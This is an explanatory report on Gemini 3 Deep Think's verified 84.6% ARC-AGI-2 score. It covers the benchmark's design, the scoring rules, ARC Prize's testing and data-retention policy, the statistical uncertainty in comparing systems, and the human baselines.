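# Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026

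## The February 2026 result and the puzzles behind it

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark that compares AI systems on a fixed set of small puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule behind the change, and applies it to a new grid. On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends much more computation on a question before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, reported that the upgraded system scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The test cost $13.62 per puzzle at retail prices. The system scored 96.0% on ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier version of the benchmark.

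Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, listed the ARC-AGI-2 score alongside results in mathematics, competitive programming and a broad academic exam, and 9to5Google (2026) carried the same list that day. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the new version in the Gemini app immediately. That plan cost $250 a month in December 2025, according to Android Central's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is Google's 'most advanced reasoning feature'*. For the first time, Google also offered Deep Think through an API, which lets other software send questions to the model, but only to researchers, engineers and companies chosen for an early-access programme. Anyone outside that programme could type a few puzzles into the app by hand, but running a hundred or more under controlled conditions wasn't practical, so in practice the public had to rely on ARC Prize for the score.

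Deep Think is a mode that runs on a Gemini model, not a separate product. In December 2025, users selected Gemini 3 Pro from the list of models and then turned Deep Think on. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credited its results to "advanced parallel reasoning", which means exploring several hypotheses at the same time. Google aims the mode at science, research and engineering, where users may be willing to wait for a better answer.

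The earlier version of Deep Think had scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a result people often misdate to December. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) published the score on 18 November 2025, the day Gemini 3 came out, and noted that ARC Prize had verified it and that the system had been able to run code. Only safety testers had access to Deep Think then. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* discussed the score as part of the Gemini 3 launch. On 4 December Google released that version to its Ultra subscribers and repeated the 45.1%, which probably caused the confusion. The two results are 86 days apart. Counting from the December release gives 70 days and makes the improvement look faster than it was.

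### What Chollet wanted to measure

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the puzzles around an argument about what intelligence is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to the habit of judging AI systems by their skill at one task, such as a board game. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, so a high level of skill reveals little about how the system would handle other tasks.

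Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill at new tasks a system gets out of the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had. If two programs play Go equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after fifty, they would do equally well in a tournament, but on his account the second is far more intelligent. His formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The formal version also accounts for the range of tasks and how far each one lies from what the system has already met.

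To measure that, a test has to prevent solvers from relying on knowledge or practice. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to do this, and it was later renamed ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other benchmarks. Each task has its own rule, so solving one should help little with the next. The solver gets only a few examples, far too few for the kind of statistical learning that needs thousands. The tasks require no language or historical facts, and assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that small collections can be counted, and that a shape can be symmetrical or enclose another shape. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, cite the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on these ideas and note that children typically have them before the age of four.

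The people who write the tasks can control how much knowledge a task requires, but not how many similar grids a model saw in training. The 84.6% is therefore good evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense only if Deep Think had limited practice with such grids, and the score alone can't establish that.

### Why there is a second version

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on it at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) took this as a sign that the benchmark was approaching saturation, the point at which leading systems all score too high for a test to distinguish them.

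The first version of the benchmark also had older problems. The best entry in the first public competition, in 2020, solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%. Most of the successful programs used some form of brute-force search, trying combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduced the examples. This takes computing power but very little of what Chollet meant by intelligence. So for the second version, the foundation removed from the evaluation sets every task that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*.

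ARC-AGI-2 tasks have larger grids with more objects than ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and they combine ideas. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks require only a single transformation, such as "objects fall down". In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole with the same shape. In others, every step depends on the result of the step before, so the solver can't work out the final grid directly. Some tasks have rules that depend on context, such as stacking shapes on the left or right according to the colour of their outline. Others define symbols within the task. For example, a small rectangle with holes may set the colour for every shape with the same number of holes, and the solver has to discover that the rectangle is a key.

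People take an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 5 minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), although the 2025 paper gives a lower average of 2.7 minutes for the second version. AI systems solved far fewer tasks on the second version than on the first. In May 2025, the released o3 model at its medium setting scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and Chollet and his co-authors regard any score under 5% as noise.

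### One puzzle worked through

The following task is invented and much smaller than the real ones, but it has the same format and a rule that depends on context. Each column of the table is one three-by-three grid.

| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 🟥⬛⬛ | 🟥⬛⬛ | 🟩⬛⬛ | 🟩🟦⬛ | 🟥⬛⬛ |
| ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛🟦⬛ | ⬛⬛🟦 |
| ⬛🟦⬛ | 🟦🟦🟦 | ⬛🟦⬛ | ⬛🟦⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ |

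In both examples a single blue cell sits in the middle of the bottom row. In the first it spreads sideways until it fills its row, and in the second it spreads upwards until it fills its column. The two inputs differ in one respect only, the colour of the top left corner, so the corner must be what decides the direction: red for the row, green for the column. The test input has a red corner and a blue cell at the right-hand end of the middle row. The blue therefore fills the middle row, and everything else stays as it was:

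| Answer |
|---|
| 🟥⬛⬛ |
| 🟦🟦🟦 |
| ⬛⬛⬛ |

A solver who noticed only that "the bottom row turns blue when the corner is red" would explain the first example but get the test wrong. Two examples usually fit more than one rule. People find one of these rules natural, and a good part of the difficulty for a machine is choosing the same one.

A model receives the task as digits. The table below the surface is a text file, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* explains that the choice of colour for each digit is arbitrary. With 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green, the same puzzle looks like this:

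```
{
  "train": [
    {"input":  [[2,0,0],[0,0,0],[0,1,0]],
     "output": [[2,0,0],[0,0,0],[1,1,1]]},
    {"input":  [[3,0,0],[0,0,0],[0,1,0]],
     "output": [[3,1,0],[0,1,0],[0,1,0]]}
  ],
  "test": [
    {"input":  [[2,0,0],[0,0,1],[0,0,0]]}
  ]
}
```

The correct reply is `[[2,0,0],[1,1,1],[0,0,0]]`, where each inner list is one row of the grid. A filled row is easy to spot in this form because its three 1s are side by side, but a filled column is spread over three lists, so the solver has to notice that its cells share a position. A person looking at the grid sees this at a glance. Real tasks use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells (900 digits), and a typical task has three example pairs.

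### How the score is counted

An answer counts only if the output grid has the right dimensions and every cell is correct. A grid with one wrong cell out of 900 gets no credit. But the solver may submit two attempts for each test input, and only one has to be correct. People were also allowed two attempts when ARC Prize tested them on the tasks. In the puzzle above, a solver unable to decide between the row and the column could submit an answer for each and get full credit.

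Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods note that accompanied the February release, describes Gemini scores as based on a single attempt unless otherwise specified. Its ARC-AGI-2 figure comes directly from ARC Prize, so the two-attempt rule applies to it.

Some tasks have more than one test input. Of the candidate tasks that Chollet and his co-authors tried on people, 68% had one, 29% had two, and the rest had three or four. ARC Prize's own descriptions of how to score a task with several test inputs differ slightly. *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, ARC Prize's repository of published tasks, says a solver must answer every test input correctly to solve the task. (The same page allows two attempts in one place and three in another; three appears to be a leftover.) ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* describes an average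 over all test outputs, which gives partial credit. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models for the benchmark, also describes partial credit, but it calculates the fraction of test inputs answered correctly in each task and then averages those fractions over the tasks.

If the invented puzzle had a second test input, with a green corner instead of a red one, and the solver got only the first input right, the task would earn 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and one half under the task-by-task rule.

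The 84.6% score shows that ARC Prize gave partial credit. ARC Prize scored Deep Think on 120 tasks, and it uses a single run rather than an average of several. If every task earned either 0 or 1, the nearest possible scores would be 84.2% (101 tasks) and 85.0% (102 tasks). A total of 101.5 tasks gives 84.6%, which is the score the task-by-task rule would produce if Deep Think solved 101 tasks and half of a two-part task. Averaging over all test outputs might give the same figure, depending on how many test inputs the unpublished tasks contain, but the two methods would rarely differ by much for a score this high.

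A task with a single test input is worth 0.83 of a percentage point, so a gap of a point or two between systems is a difference of one or two puzzles.

### Four sets of tasks

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,360 tasks in four sets, and a percentage means little until one knows which set it comes from.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Anyone | Teaching the format and the basic ideas |
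| Public | 120 | Anyone | Researchers' own testing |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, though the tasks pass through companies' servers during tests | Scoring commercial models; provisional ranking in the competition |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted parties | Final scoring in the competition |

Sources disagree about the first row. Chollet and his co-authors, in their January 2026 report on the previous year's competition, give 400 training tasks, all from ARC-AGI-1. The published repository contains 1,000, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, gives the same count. The smaller number seems to be left over from ARC-AGI-1, which had 400 training tasks and another 400 public evaluation tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that 767 of the 1,000 training tasks in ARC-AGI-2 come from the first version and 233 are new. So 1,000 is the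 right figure, and about three quarters of the training set has been on the internet for years.

The evaluation sets are much fresher, with only 6 of the 120 public tasks coming from ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize kept a task for any of the three evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, and it sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. It did not balance the training tasks this way, and they range from trivial to very hard. Because the evaluation sets are closely matched in difficulty, harder puzzles cannot explain why a system does clearly better on the public set than on the semi-private one. The most likely reason is that the system, or the people who built it, had already seen the public tasks.

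The 84.6% comes from the semi-private set. ARC Prize calls it "semi-private" because the foundation has to send the puzzles to a company's computers to test its commercial model, which makes the secrecy incomplete. The foundation never sends the private set to outside companies, so a model that runs only on Google's servers cannot be tested on it.

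## How ARC Prize tested and verified the score

ARC Prize itself ran Deep Think on the semi-private set, using its own software, and Google quoted the result. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified Official Testing Policy* describes the procedure most fully. Its most detailed version dates from November 2026, nine months after the run, so some of its rules may be newer than the score.

### From configuration file to published score

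For each new model, ARC Prize writes a configuration, a short entry in a text file that sets the model's name, reasoning level and maximum reply length. Two weeks before the Deep Think release, ARC Prize Foundation's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), the guide to the test code, contained a sample entry for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The sample limits replies to 4,096 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and sets their randomness to zero. It also lists the provider's prices, $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The test code passes any extra settings in the entry straight to the provider's software, so anyone reading the file can see whether ARC Prize switched on something unusual.

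The code then sends the tasks to the provider and saves the replies. If a request fails, for example because the server is busy, the code sends it again without using up one of the two attempts. A separate script compares the saved grids with the correct ones, which stay with ARC Prize. All this code is open source, so anyone with API access to a model can run the same procedure on the public tasks.

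The prompt presents the task, and the model has to reply with a grid. ARC Prize does not place the model inside an agent, software that lets a model act, look at the result and act again. Since late 2025, ARC Prize has had a separate leaderboard category for refinement systems, which make a commercial model propose, check and revise its answers. Deep Think may also do a lot of proposing and checking, but ARC Prize can't see this because it happens inside Google's service, which returns only the output.

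ARC Prize runs the whole set once and reports that score. Google was more careful with the small benchmarks it ran itself, averaging Deep Think's results over 4 runs for the mathematics Olympiad and 8 for the physics and chemistry Olympiads, according to Google DeepMind's methods note for the same release.

Language models rarely give the same replies twice, so a second run on the same tasks would probably have produced a slightly different score. Suppose Deep Think always solves 90 of the 120 tasks, never solves 7, and has an even chance on each of the other 23. Its average would be 84.6%, and single runs would typically land about 2 points above or below that. With a different mix of easy and hard tasks, the typical deviation could be larger, but not above about 3.3 points, as long as luck on one task doesn't affect the others. Variation of this size is far too small to explain the rise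 from 45.1%, but it could easily reverse the order of two systems a couple of points apart.

No run on the semi-private set may cost more than $10,000, or about $83 per task. The Deep Think run cost roughly $1,634, or $13.62 per task, well under the limit. The limit would have stopped the most expensive setting of the o3 preview, which cost an estimated $20,000 per task on ARC-AGI-1. According to the notes on ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also cover the older versions, ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as wrong, so technical problems at the provider can only lower a score.

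For the public tasks, ARC Prize publishes the model's outputs, the time and cost of each run, and the score on each task. These are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. For the semi-private set, it releases the overall score and the cost per task, but withholds the puzzles and the model's replies because a correct reply would give away the answer. Outsiders therefore can't examine the 18 or 19 puzzles that Deep Think got wrong to see whether they have something in common.

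ARC Prize gives itself 30 days after a model's public release to publish a result it obtained beforehand, and sponsors can't impose a longer delay. The Deep Think score came out on the day of the release, so Google must have given ARC Prize access in advance.

### Could Deep Think run code?

ARC Prize leaves tools off by default, including code execution. It rules out web search in particular because a model that searched for help with a semi-private puzzle could leak the puzzle to the web. If ARC Prize allows a tool, it commits to declaring this in the model's configuration.

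Being able to run code would be a real advantage on these puzzles. For the invented puzzle with the red and green corners, a model could write the rule as a five-line program, run it on both examples and compare the results with the correct grids. Without code, the model has to do the same check in its written reasoning, where it's easy to misplace a cell in a grid of several hundred.

Deep Think could execute code in the November 2025 run, as Hassabis and colleagues noted at the time and Doshi repeated in December. ARC Prize's software only sends a task and collects a grid, so the code presumably ran inside Google's service as part of Deep Think.

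Google has not said whether the same was true in February. Its announcement described the 84.6% only as "verified by the ARC Prize Foundation". Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, uses a later name for the February system. Its results table labels other results "No tools" or "Search + code execution", but the ARC-AGI-2 row has neither label.

It is unclear whether the February run used code execution. Google mentioned code execution twice for the earlier score but not for the new one, so the new run may not have used it. But Deep Think had code execution a few months earlier, and ARC Prize's default applies to the tools that ARC Prize turns on, which may not include tools that a provider builds into its product. If code execution was off in February, the two scores understate how much the system improved.

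### Which rules applied in February

ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* (2025) launched the verification programme on 4 November 2025, three months before the Deep Think release. Some of the other rules are harder to date, so the table gives the latest date by which each was in force. Several are probably older.

| Rule | In force by |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize runs the test itself on unpublished tasks | 4 November 2025 |
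| Donations don't affect scoring, and outside academics review the process | 4 November 2025 |
| Public test code, with a configuration for each model | 31 January 2026 |
| ARC Prize works with providers so that they keep no semi-private tasks | February 2026 |
| A zero-data-retention agreement with every provider | 6 May 2026 |
| Single run, $10,000 limit, 30-day publication rule, tools off by default, staff with a conflict of interest step aside | November 2026 |

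The uncertainty matters most for data retention. In February 2026, people discussing the result online quoted a version of the policy in which ARC Prize promised strict confidentiality agreements and close work with providers to ensure that they retained no semi-private data. By May, the policy explicitly required a zero-data-retention agreement. Google had probably agreed in some form not to keep the tasks, but whether it had signed a zero-data-retention agreement is not public.

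### What "verified" guarantees

ARC Prize created the label because companies had started to announce their own ARC-AGI scores at product launches and while raising money. Those scores weren't comparable, because the companies chose different tasks and wrote different prompts. For a verified score, ARC Prize chooses the tasks, runs the system and marks the answers. Most benchmark figures in launch announcements, including most of the others Google published that day, lack this kind of independent testing.

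The label doesn't mean that anyone outside ARC Prize checked the 84.6%. The programme has a panel of independent academics, whose first members were the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. In November 2025 ARC Prize announced that the panel would audit the testing process. A year later it described the panel's work as a high-level review of its policy and approach, not of every result, and no longer listed Van den Broeck as a member.

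When the score came out, some readers also questioned whether the test set counted as hidden. ARC Prize had promised to recognise only scores on its "hidden test set", and Google's figure came from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize sends to the companies it tests. On the wording, ARC Prize Foundation's policy classes both the semi-private and the private set as private tasks, and designates the semi-private one for commercial models. "Hidden" therefore means unpublished, and the 84.6% met the programme's own definition, though ARC Prize could have chosen a clearer word.

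The more serious part of the objection was that Deep Think runs on Google's computers, so Google could in principle copy every puzzle without ARC Prize being able to tell. AI companies often store customers' prompts temporarily, for instance to investigate misuse. ARC Prize relies on a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company agrees not to keep prompts or replies after processing them. ARC Prize can't inspect Google's data centres to confirm that they are deleted.

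Keeping the correct answers inside ARC Prize helps only a little, because a few capable employees, at about five minutes per task, could work out all 120 in a day or two. Exposure also builds up because ARC Prize tests one model after another on the same 120 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conceded in January 2026, a few weeks before the Deep Think result, that the semi-private tasks "carry some risk of leakage". They called the private set only "theoretically free from leakage", even though competition entries run on it with no internet access.

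As further defences, ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, and it tracks how scores on the public and semi-private sets compare over time. Under the current policy, it can also remove a cheating company's results, announce the removal and ban the company permanently.

The objectors had no evidence that Google had kept any tasks. They argued, correctly, that the incentive to cheat is strong and the chance of getting caught is small. But a company can also prepare for ARC-AGI-2 by practising on the published tasks and any number of imitations, without breaking a contract. Inflated scores therefore seem less likely to come from deliberate theft of the semi-private set than from permitted practice.

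### Claude Fable 5 and the retention rule

In June 2026, the retention rule left ARC Prize without a result that many people wanted to see. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. InfoQ (2026) reported that the company kept all prompts and outputs for 30 days and offered no zero-retention option for either model. Anthropic said it would not train on the stored data and would delete it after 30 days, with some exceptions.

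This wasn't enough for ARC Prize. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a report from that month, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its unpublished tasks would have been subject to the retention requirement. It said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

Other customers objected to the same terms. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a system meant to give customers the same privacy as zero data retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. ARC Prize seems to have found a way to test the original Fable 5 too, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares it with a newer Anthropic model on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles.

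The refusal is good evidence that ARC Prize takes retention seriously, which makes it more likely that the foundation had insisted on suitable terms from Google four months earlier. It is much weaker evidence about whether providers keep to the terms they agree to, because Anthropic had announced its retention period and ARC Prize knew what it was refusing.

### Restricted access and Google's donation

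ARC Prize's policy is to test public models from trusted sources, and it accepts a commercial API only from a company with gross revenue of more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with many paying customers has to build a model that works for all of them, so it has less to gain from one that is good only at the test. Google easily meets the revenue requirement. But Deep Think's API was open only to people Google had chosen, so on a strict reading of the policy, the model wasn't public.

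However, ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and its 30-day rule for unreleased models implies that it tests some of them. It had already verified the 45.1% score in November 2025, when only safety testers could use Deep Think. In a leaderboard footnote, almost certainly about that early version, ARC Prize calls the cost a provisional estimate based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices and promises a retest "once released". So the February test fit ARC Prize's normal practice, even though outside researchers couldn't repeat it.

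Google also gives ARC Prize money. By 19 March 2026, five weeks after the result, ARC Prize Foundation's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* listed Google as a $100,000 sponsor. That was twice the next largest sum on the page and about 14% of the $713,500 in disclosed donations. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI Studio, had given $5,000 personally. The page has no dates for the donations, so Google may have paid before or after the test.

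ARC Prize's rules bar sponsors from seeing unpublished tasks or influencing what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Board members and staff must disclose any personal interest in a lab, such as shares or a job offer, and stay out of decisions about testing that lab. When ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs in November 2025, it said the money would go towards ARC-AGI-3 and that all five had agreed to its standard testing policy.

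ARC Prize promises in its testing policy that sponsors have no special influence over the development of its benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with its donation page, where it tells potential donors that some of them may join advisory groups and contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and that significant contributors may be invited to join the board. However, both statements concern future tests more than the marking of an existing one.

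ARC Prize had little room for favouritism in the 84.6% score itself, because a script compares grids cell by cell and the foundation had finished writing the puzzles about a year before. It had some freedom in deciding to test a restricted model before its release and in agreeing the conditions with Google. It could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing the configuration it used for the February run and stating whether Deep Think could execute code.

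## Comparing 84.6% with other systems and with people

With partial credit, 84.6% equals about 101.5 of the 120 semi-private tasks. The size of Deep Think's lead over another system depends on how much the score could have varied by luck. Published human scores range from about 50% to 100%, so whether Deep Think is ahead of people depends on which score one uses.

### How much luck is in the score

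If ARC Prize had written 120 different tasks of the same kind and difficulty, Deep Think would probably have scored a little more or a little less. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a score p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives

√(0.846 × 0.154 / 120) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of the system's long-run average about 95% of the time, so a reasonable range for Deep Think is 78% to 91%. (This shortcut is slightly off for scores near the top of the scale. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives 77% to 90%.)

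The 3.3 points cover luck in both the choice of puzzles and Deep Think's answers to them. In the earlier example, where Deep Think has an even chance of solving each of 23 tasks, luck in the answers contributes about 2.0 points and luck in the choice of puzzles about 2.6. Because these errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 3.3, rather than their sum, 4.6.

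The standard error doesn't account for variation between runs that affects many tasks at once. If Google's servers had been overloaded on the day of the test and had cut long answers short, the score would have dropped. One run isn't enough to detect this. The standard error also doesn't account for any practice Deep Think had on similar puzzles, which would raise its score on new tasks in the same style too.

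ARC Prize offers its competition's grand prize for a score of 85%, or 102 tasks, which is half a task more than Deep Think solved. That gap is too small to be meaningful, given a standard error of about four tasks. Deep Think couldn't have won the prize anyway, because ARC Prize awards it for scores on the private set and requires entries to run offline on four graphics processors within 12 hours.

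### Other verified scores in February 2026

The table gives verified scores on the semi-private set at the end of February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists the results for the ordinary models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. ARC Prize (2025) published the score for the refinement system, which the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro.

| System | Reasoning setting | Score | Equivalent in tasks |
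|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February version | Deep Think mode | 84.6% | 101.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 77.1% | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Max | 68.8% | 82.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Max | 58.3% | 70 |
| Poetiq's system on Gemini 3 Pro | Not stated | 54% | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 52.9% | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, November version | Deep Think mode | 45.1% | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 31.1% | 37 |

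Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February, a week after the Deep Think result, according to TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*. When Deep Think was released, its closest rival in the table was therefore Claude Opus 4.6.

The reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Each company has its own scale, so Google's High and Anthropic's Max can't be compared directly. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* explains that High is the top of three levels for Gemini 3.1 Pro and that Deep Think is a separate mode. According to Google DeepMind's methods note, Google compared Deep Think with rivals at their maximum settings wherever results were available, so it didn't get its lead by choosing weak settings for them.

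The effort setting hardly changes Claude Opus 4.6's score. Anthropic reported a verified 69.2% at High effort with an allowance of 120,000 thinking tokens, which is half a task better than at Max. Anthropic attributes the similar scores to the model using up its allowance at every effort level. Deep Think leads the Max result by 15.8 points and the High result by 15.4.

A more important problem is that the table mixes different kinds of system. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% without changing the model. Deep Think is also a way of running a model, and it costs far more per task than the ordinary models in the table. The table therefore supports the claim that Google had the highest-scoring system in February, but not that Google's underlying model was 16 points better than Anthropic's, because nobody ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a comparable mode.

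The word "preview" could also cause confusion. Google calls Gemini 3.1 Pro a preview because it is an early public release, but the ARC Prize Foundation uses it on its leaderboard for unofficial results that may rest on incomplete testing. Google DeepMind labels the 77.1% as verified by ARC Prize, so it seems to be a full result.

Entries in the yearly competition scored far lower. The best entry of 2025, from a team called NVARC, got 24.03% on the private set, Chollet and colleagues reported. That set is about as hard as the semi-private set used for Deep Think, so the different sets explain almost none of the gap. The competition's hardware limits probably explain much of it.

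### Which leads are too large to be luck

Comparing two scores requires the standard error of their difference. If the scores are independent, this is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Deep Think's standard error is 3.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.3² + 4.2²) ≈ 5.4 points.

Deep Think's lead of 15.8 points over Claude Opus 4.6 is about three standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by that much only about once in 300 comparisons, so Deep Think was almost certainly better at these puzzles. Its leads over the systems below Opus 4.6 in the table are all more than four standard errors.

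The lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is much less certain. The difference is 7.5 points, with a standard error of 5.1, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. It would be surprising if Deep Think's extra computation gave it no advantage, but these two scores alone are weak evidence of one.

This method overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of puzzles, when both systems took the same test. If the set happened to contain many easy puzzles, both would have benefited, and much of that luck cancels out of the difference. Only the tasks that one system solved and the other failed help to distinguish them.

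Deep Think's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is nine tasks. Ignoring partial credit, the published percentages fit a case in which Deep Think solved nine tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, with no tasks going the other way. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all nine going the same way would be 1 in 256. The percentages also fit a case in which Deep Think alone solved 23 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 14. The lead is still nine, but equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.

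ARC Prize does publish results like these for the public set. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows which of the 120 public tasks a later Anthropic model solved at two effort levels:

| | Solved at High | Failed at High |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved at Max** | 106 | 8 |
| **Failed at Max** | 3 | 3 |

Max was five tasks ahead, 114 to 109. The standard error of this difference is 3.3 points by the separate-sets method and 2.7 using the task-by-task data. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so the table is only weak evidence that the extra effort helped.

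ARC Prize could publish how many semi-private tasks Deep Think solved that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, and vice versa. These two numbers would settle most of the doubt about how the systems compare, without revealing anything about the puzzles.

### How ARC Prize tested people

When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it published two human scores from the same study: 100% for a panel of "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average person. Deep Think's 84.6% is 15.4 points below the panel's score and 24.6 points above the average person's.

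ARC Prize tested 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025, most of them in San Diego. They worked alone at computers in a conference room, with up to 34 people present at once. Each person completed a short survey and a tutorial on the interface, then received a random selection of candidate tasks. A session lasted 90 minutes. Participants got $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each task they solved. Some came more than once, for a total of 515 sessions.

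The participants came from many occupations, and Chollet and colleagues describe them as members of the general public. ARC Prize found no clear relationship between how well they did and their occupation, experience with programming or mathematics, or how good they thought they were at puzzles. Participants differed considerably in speed and accuracy, and the faster ones tended to be more accurate.

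ARC Prize judged the difficulty of each candidate task by how many people solved it. If a task had several test inputs, a person had to solve only one of them to count towards the minimum of two solvers.

People attempted test inputs 13,405 times across all the candidate tasks, including those ARC Prize later rejected, and succeeded 8,277 times, or 62%. ARC Prize counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked at a large grid for ten seconds and moved on to an easier one was counted as failing the first.

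### Why the panel score is 100%

The panel's 100% means that at least two people solved each task, though not necessarily the same two each time. Suppose five people try the same ten tasks, each person solves six, and exactly three people solve each task. Each person scores 60%, but the panel scores 100%.

ARC Prize kept only the candidate tasks that at least two people had solved, so the panel would have scored 100% on them however hard the original candidates were.

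*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the leaderboard is misleading for this reason. The leaderboard's human score for ARC-AGI-1 is 98%, which one person got by trying all 100 private tasks. A second person scored 97%, and between them they solved every task. The designers made ARC-AGI-2 harder than ARC-AGI-1, but listing human scores of 100% for ARC-AGI-2 and 98% for ARC-AGI-1 makes the newer version look slightly easier for people. The post adds that, as far as its author knows, no one has scored 100% on the semi-private set.

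The panel score shows whether ordinary people can solve each task, which is what ARC Prize most wanted to know. ARC Prize says it aims to find tasks that people can do and AI can't. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls this property "solvability" and treats it as the most basic measure of human performance. The problem is that the panel score is listed in the same column as the scores of individual AI systems.

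A like-for-like comparison would pool the AI systems' results too. In the Claude Opus 5 results above, the best score at either effort level was 114 of the 120 public tasks (95%). Counting every task solved at one or both levels raises the total to 117 (97.5%).

### The average person

The LessWrong post also estimates the average person's score on the semi-private set. Based on a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, it says an average of about 4.8 people solved each task in that set. Chollet and colleagues wrote that about 9 or 10 people attempted each task. Dividing 4.8 by 9 gives 53%, and by 10 gives 48%, so the post gives an estimate of "53% or lower".

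This estimate is probably too low, because the figure of 9 or 10 seems to count some people twice. ARC Prize's study covered 1,417 tasks with 1,848 test inputs. Dividing the 13,405 tries by the number of tasks gives 9.5, which matches ARC Prize's figure, but someone who tried both test inputs of a two-part task counts twice. The chart appears to count the people who solved each test input, so the 13,405 tries should be divided by 1,848 instead. That gives about 7.3 people per test input, and 4.8 out of 7.3 is 66%.

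Another figure in the paper supports the smaller number, 7.3 people per task. After selecting the tasks, Chollet and colleagues found that people had succeeded on 75% of attempts, averaged by task. This average seems to include the easier training tasks, which had about 6.4 solvers each, according to the chart estimate in the post. If 9 or 10 people tried each task, even the training tasks would average only 64% to 71%, so the training and evaluation tasks together couldn't reach 75%. With 7.3 people per task, the training tasks would average 88% and the evaluation tasks 66%, and a mixture of the two could easily give 75%.

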